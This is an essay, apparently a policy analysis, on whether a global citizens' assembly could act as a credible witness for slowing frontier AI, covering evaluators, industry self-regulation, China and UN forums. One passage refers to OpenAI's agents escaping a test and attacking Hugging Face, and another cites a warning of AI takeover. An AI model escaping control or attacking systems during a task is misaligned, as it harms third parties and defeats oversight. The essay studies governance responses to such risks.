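The companies' calls for a slower pace are weak evidence that they are in a stag hunt, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down. Their promise to admit evaluators is better evidence if they keep it, because evaluators with real access would expose a company that was only pretending.

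### A witness that rivals would believe

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators could provide the verification. But a company has little reason to trust evaluators engaged by a rival to apply the rival's own risk thresholds, and a rival government has even less. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains more broadly that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

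OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. As Austin notes, that organisation works only because a federal agency supervises it, and the AI companies' version has no such supervisor. The companies also fund the new body, so it is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

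Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier companies and national governments. Evaluators would examine the companies from the inside, and the assembly would provide the credibility that company-appointed evaluators lack. According to the essay's title, the people should also set the pace of frontier AI.

Neither a company nor a single government could convene an assembly that is independent on those terms. The UN, which Landemore proposed in August, is the obvious candidate, although its members are governments and it depends on them for money. The assembly's findings would not need legal force if the game really is a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang rely on assurance rather than coercion, and a credible report that every company had kept to the agreed pace would give each of them a reason to continue. In a prisoner's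 dilemma, a company that read the same report would see a chance to get ahead of its rivals by breaking the agreement.

Members chosen by lottery have some advantages as witnesses. Few would have a career or fortune that depended on what the assembly found, and a company could not know in advance which people to try to influence. But members would need evaluators to interpret the records of a training run, so a government that distrusted the evaluators could trust the findings only if it believed that a hundred laypeople had caught any deception.

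For nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends technical inspectors, whose findings go to a board of 35 governments. States that distrust each other have often accepted the results. A citizens' assembly could complement such inspectors by choosing the thresholds and hearing from the inspectors' critics, while the inspectors take the measurements.

### Which tasks suit an assembly

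In the Effective Altruism Forum post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance.

| Task | Does it suit an assembly? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State values and acceptable risks | Yes | The question is what people want, and they can take months to answer it |
| Diagnose a technical incident | No | The work is urgent and specialised, and the details may be dangerous to share |
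| Respond to an emergency | Only by setting limits in advance | Officials must act fast, but within bounds the public has accepted |
| Review conduct afterwards | Yes | Members can compare what institutions did with the agreed norms |

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents can illustrate how an assembly, a regulator and engineers could divide the work. Before the attack, an assembly might have decided that a regulator could suspend a company's tests for 14 days without a court order if it published its reasons. Once the agents had escaped, engineers would have traced what they did, and the regulator would have decided whether to suspend OpenAI's tests. Months later, an assembly would have asked whether OpenAI had taken only the kinds of risk the public had accepted, and whether the regulator had stayed within its limits.

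The first task matters because company executives currently perform it. Austin quotes Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Xiyue would give an assembly questions such as how many bad things to accept and who they may happen to.

The last task comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, and it most needs legal powers. California's attorney general complains that OpenAI gave evasive answers even to a subpoena, and an assembly without the power to compel answers would probably learn less.

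Values and technical judgement are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Members might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, which is a value judgement. But nobody can measure that chance reliably for a frontier model, so specialists would decide what the limit allowed. Members would keep more control by choosing rules that outsiders can check are being followed, such as a ban on tests with live internet access unless an outside evaluator has approved them.

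Landemore and Tang's proposal involves two kinds of task. An assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk to accept for faster progress, but confirming that several companies kept to the agreed pace in a given month is closer to a technical diagnosis.

### Speed and secrecy

Snohomish County took 11 months to go from its council's vote to its assembly's recommendations. A global assembly would take longer and may not have enough time. Kornbluh cites Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who warned of "a meaningful risk" that AI will take over within six to 12 months. If he is right, even Landemore's first tier could finish too late.

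She answers that the fast tier would already have produced at least a rough public statement whenever time ran out. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes panels chosen by lottery that can reconvene quickly, which would save the months organisers spend on recruitment. Xiyue would have assemblies set limits before an emergency. This seems the most practical of these replies because the assembly could then work slowly. However, it works only for emergencies that somebody foresees, and the conditions that California and Delaware set for OpenAI in 2025 concentrated on releases, not tests.

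Secrecy is also a difficulty, because evaluators with an employee's access will see trade secrets and, more seriously, methods of attack that criminals could copy. Xiyue warns that sharing such details with an assembly could create new risks, but Tang said in the Japanese interview that every check on AI must be thoroughly open.

These positions are partly compatible. An evaluator can publish which tests it ran, who chose them and whether the model passed, while withholding the working attack. An assembly that states values needs little more than that, but one that serves as a witness does, because a suspicious government would want to check the very details that were withheld.

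### Who writes the summary and who pays

Nobody could read hundreds of millions of answers, so AI models would have to summarise them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, a study of people's beliefs in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. They also tended to compress moral differences. Such a model could make devout people's answers sound blandly secular in its summary, and few readers would notice.

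Landemore suggests that several models could debate the draft and leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. Researchers could also examine the models' internal workings. She admits that a few companies would still control all the models. A more direct check would be to send the draft back to a random sample of participants and ask whether they recognised their own views in it. OpenAI did not do this in its 2025 survey.

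Landemore also wants the heads of AI companies to put substantial resources into the process, because no government is moving fast enough to organise it alone. A company that pays for a consultation can leave out an awkward question, or stop paying after an unwelcome answer. She relies on the UN to prevent this, but it would convene only the last stage, after the companies had asked the first questions and written the first draft.

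The companies could instead pay a fixed sum in advance into a fund controlled by an independent board. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar separation for evaluators, with a clearinghouse to accredit and fund them. The board would also have to choose the assembly's questions, because a company that chose them could leave out any that threatened its interests, even if it had no control over the money.

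### Whether China would take part

Landemore and Tang's own reasoning implies that a slowdown would fail without China, because fear of China is the main excuse for the American race. Including China in Landemore's first tier would be difficult, because OpenAI, Google and Meta do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. Even a billion participants elsewhere would be only about an eighth of humanity. Landemore also appeals to Chinese technology leaders, whose chatbots could ask the same questions. But their companies have to follow state censorship rules, so outsiders would have trouble judging how freely people had answered.

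An assembly chosen by lottery can include people in China. The Global Assembly, which met online in 2021 to discuss climate change, had Chinese members among its 100. But climate change was a safer subject than the conduct of China's leading technology companies, and nobody asked those members to certify anything about their government.

American officials might also reject a global assembly's verdict on American companies, because an assembly of 100 people that mirrored the world's population would have only about four members from the United States, compared with 18 from India and 17 from China. Chinese officials might distrust an assembly that Western academics had designed. Organisers could give more seats to countries with frontier companies, but that would remove the main reason to listen to the assembly, which is that it mirrors the world's population.

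Landemore expects the disadvantages of exclusion to persuade reluctant countries. That may work for countries that must import chips and have few alternatives. It is less likely to work for China, because the country's AI programme has continued despite US restrictions on advanced chip sales since 2022.

### Findings that nobody has to obey

The political scientist Henry Farrell finds much of this debate remote from real politics. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he complains that the results of one proposed process would be binding only if OpenAI decided so. He argues that actual democracy is a struggle over power and resources, which at its best produces civil peace and some good policies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, he and Hahrie Han criticise researchers for focusing on lotteries and deliberation and neglecting the lasting publics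 through which people act together.

The American ballot measures on data centres support Farrell's view, because local groups blocked projects without an assembly chosen by lottery. But state law let those groups petition for a vote, and no law anywhere lets people petition for a vote on the pace of frontier AI. An assembly may be easier to create than a right to petition for that vote.

Landemore replies that a norm can gain weight over decades, even though many governments violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights daily. The declaration's history supports her point about influence, but the process was too slow for a plan based on the fear that only a few years remain. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that turned most of its principles into binding law took effect only in 1976.

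A legislature could give an assembly some force sooner. The EU, for example, could require any company that sells a frontier model in Europe to publish a reply to the assembly's findings, much as South Korea's draft decree would require government agencies to do. This would be a mild obligation, but it would make the companies explain themselves to people they had not chosen.

Legislators would have some public support for this. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin cites a finding that 86 per cent would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development. An assembly could still be useful, because a short poll question does not show what people would give up for a slower pace, or whether they would still want it if China kept racing. Members of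 an assembly could spend a weekend on each of these questions.

### What exists so far

The Global Assembly of 2021 is the nearest precedent. Its organisers used a lottery to choose 100 points on the map, weighted by population. Local organisations recruited candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose the members. The members issued a climate declaration, which no government had to answer.

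*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described plans for a Global Citizens' Assembly that would activate and educate millions of people, starting with climate change and the COP30 summit in Brazil. Patel and Wilson hoped that such an institution could later counter the nationalist race in AI, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that it had held an assembly on frontier models.

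It does support a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI, along with about 30 other organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India. Connected by Data acts as the campaign's interim secretariat. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the campaign's report, which proposes linking local deliberation with international forums so that communities can influence global decisions and become allies for reform at home. In September 2026 the campaign scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. This work resembles the distributed dialogue of 2024 more than a single global assembly.

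Among international forums, it most wants to influence the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025 together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. The panel first met in March 2026, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July. Governments use the Dialogue to discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society, but it cannot bind any of them. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot address much of what the US and Chinese governments fear losing by slowing down.

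An assembly could review the scientific panel's reports, as in the first of the 2024 designs. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and decline if they lose the balance between them. A citizens' review might add legitimacy from outside governments, but it would also give governments that disliked a finding another group to blame.

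The campaign launched its report around the time of the Geneva meetings. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, due in New York in 2027. These included practical steps to support a citizens' track, which suggests that the first Dialogue had not established one. By early December there was no sign that the UN had agreed to give citizens chosen by lottery a formal place at the 2027 Dialogue, or to convene a global assembly on frontier AI.
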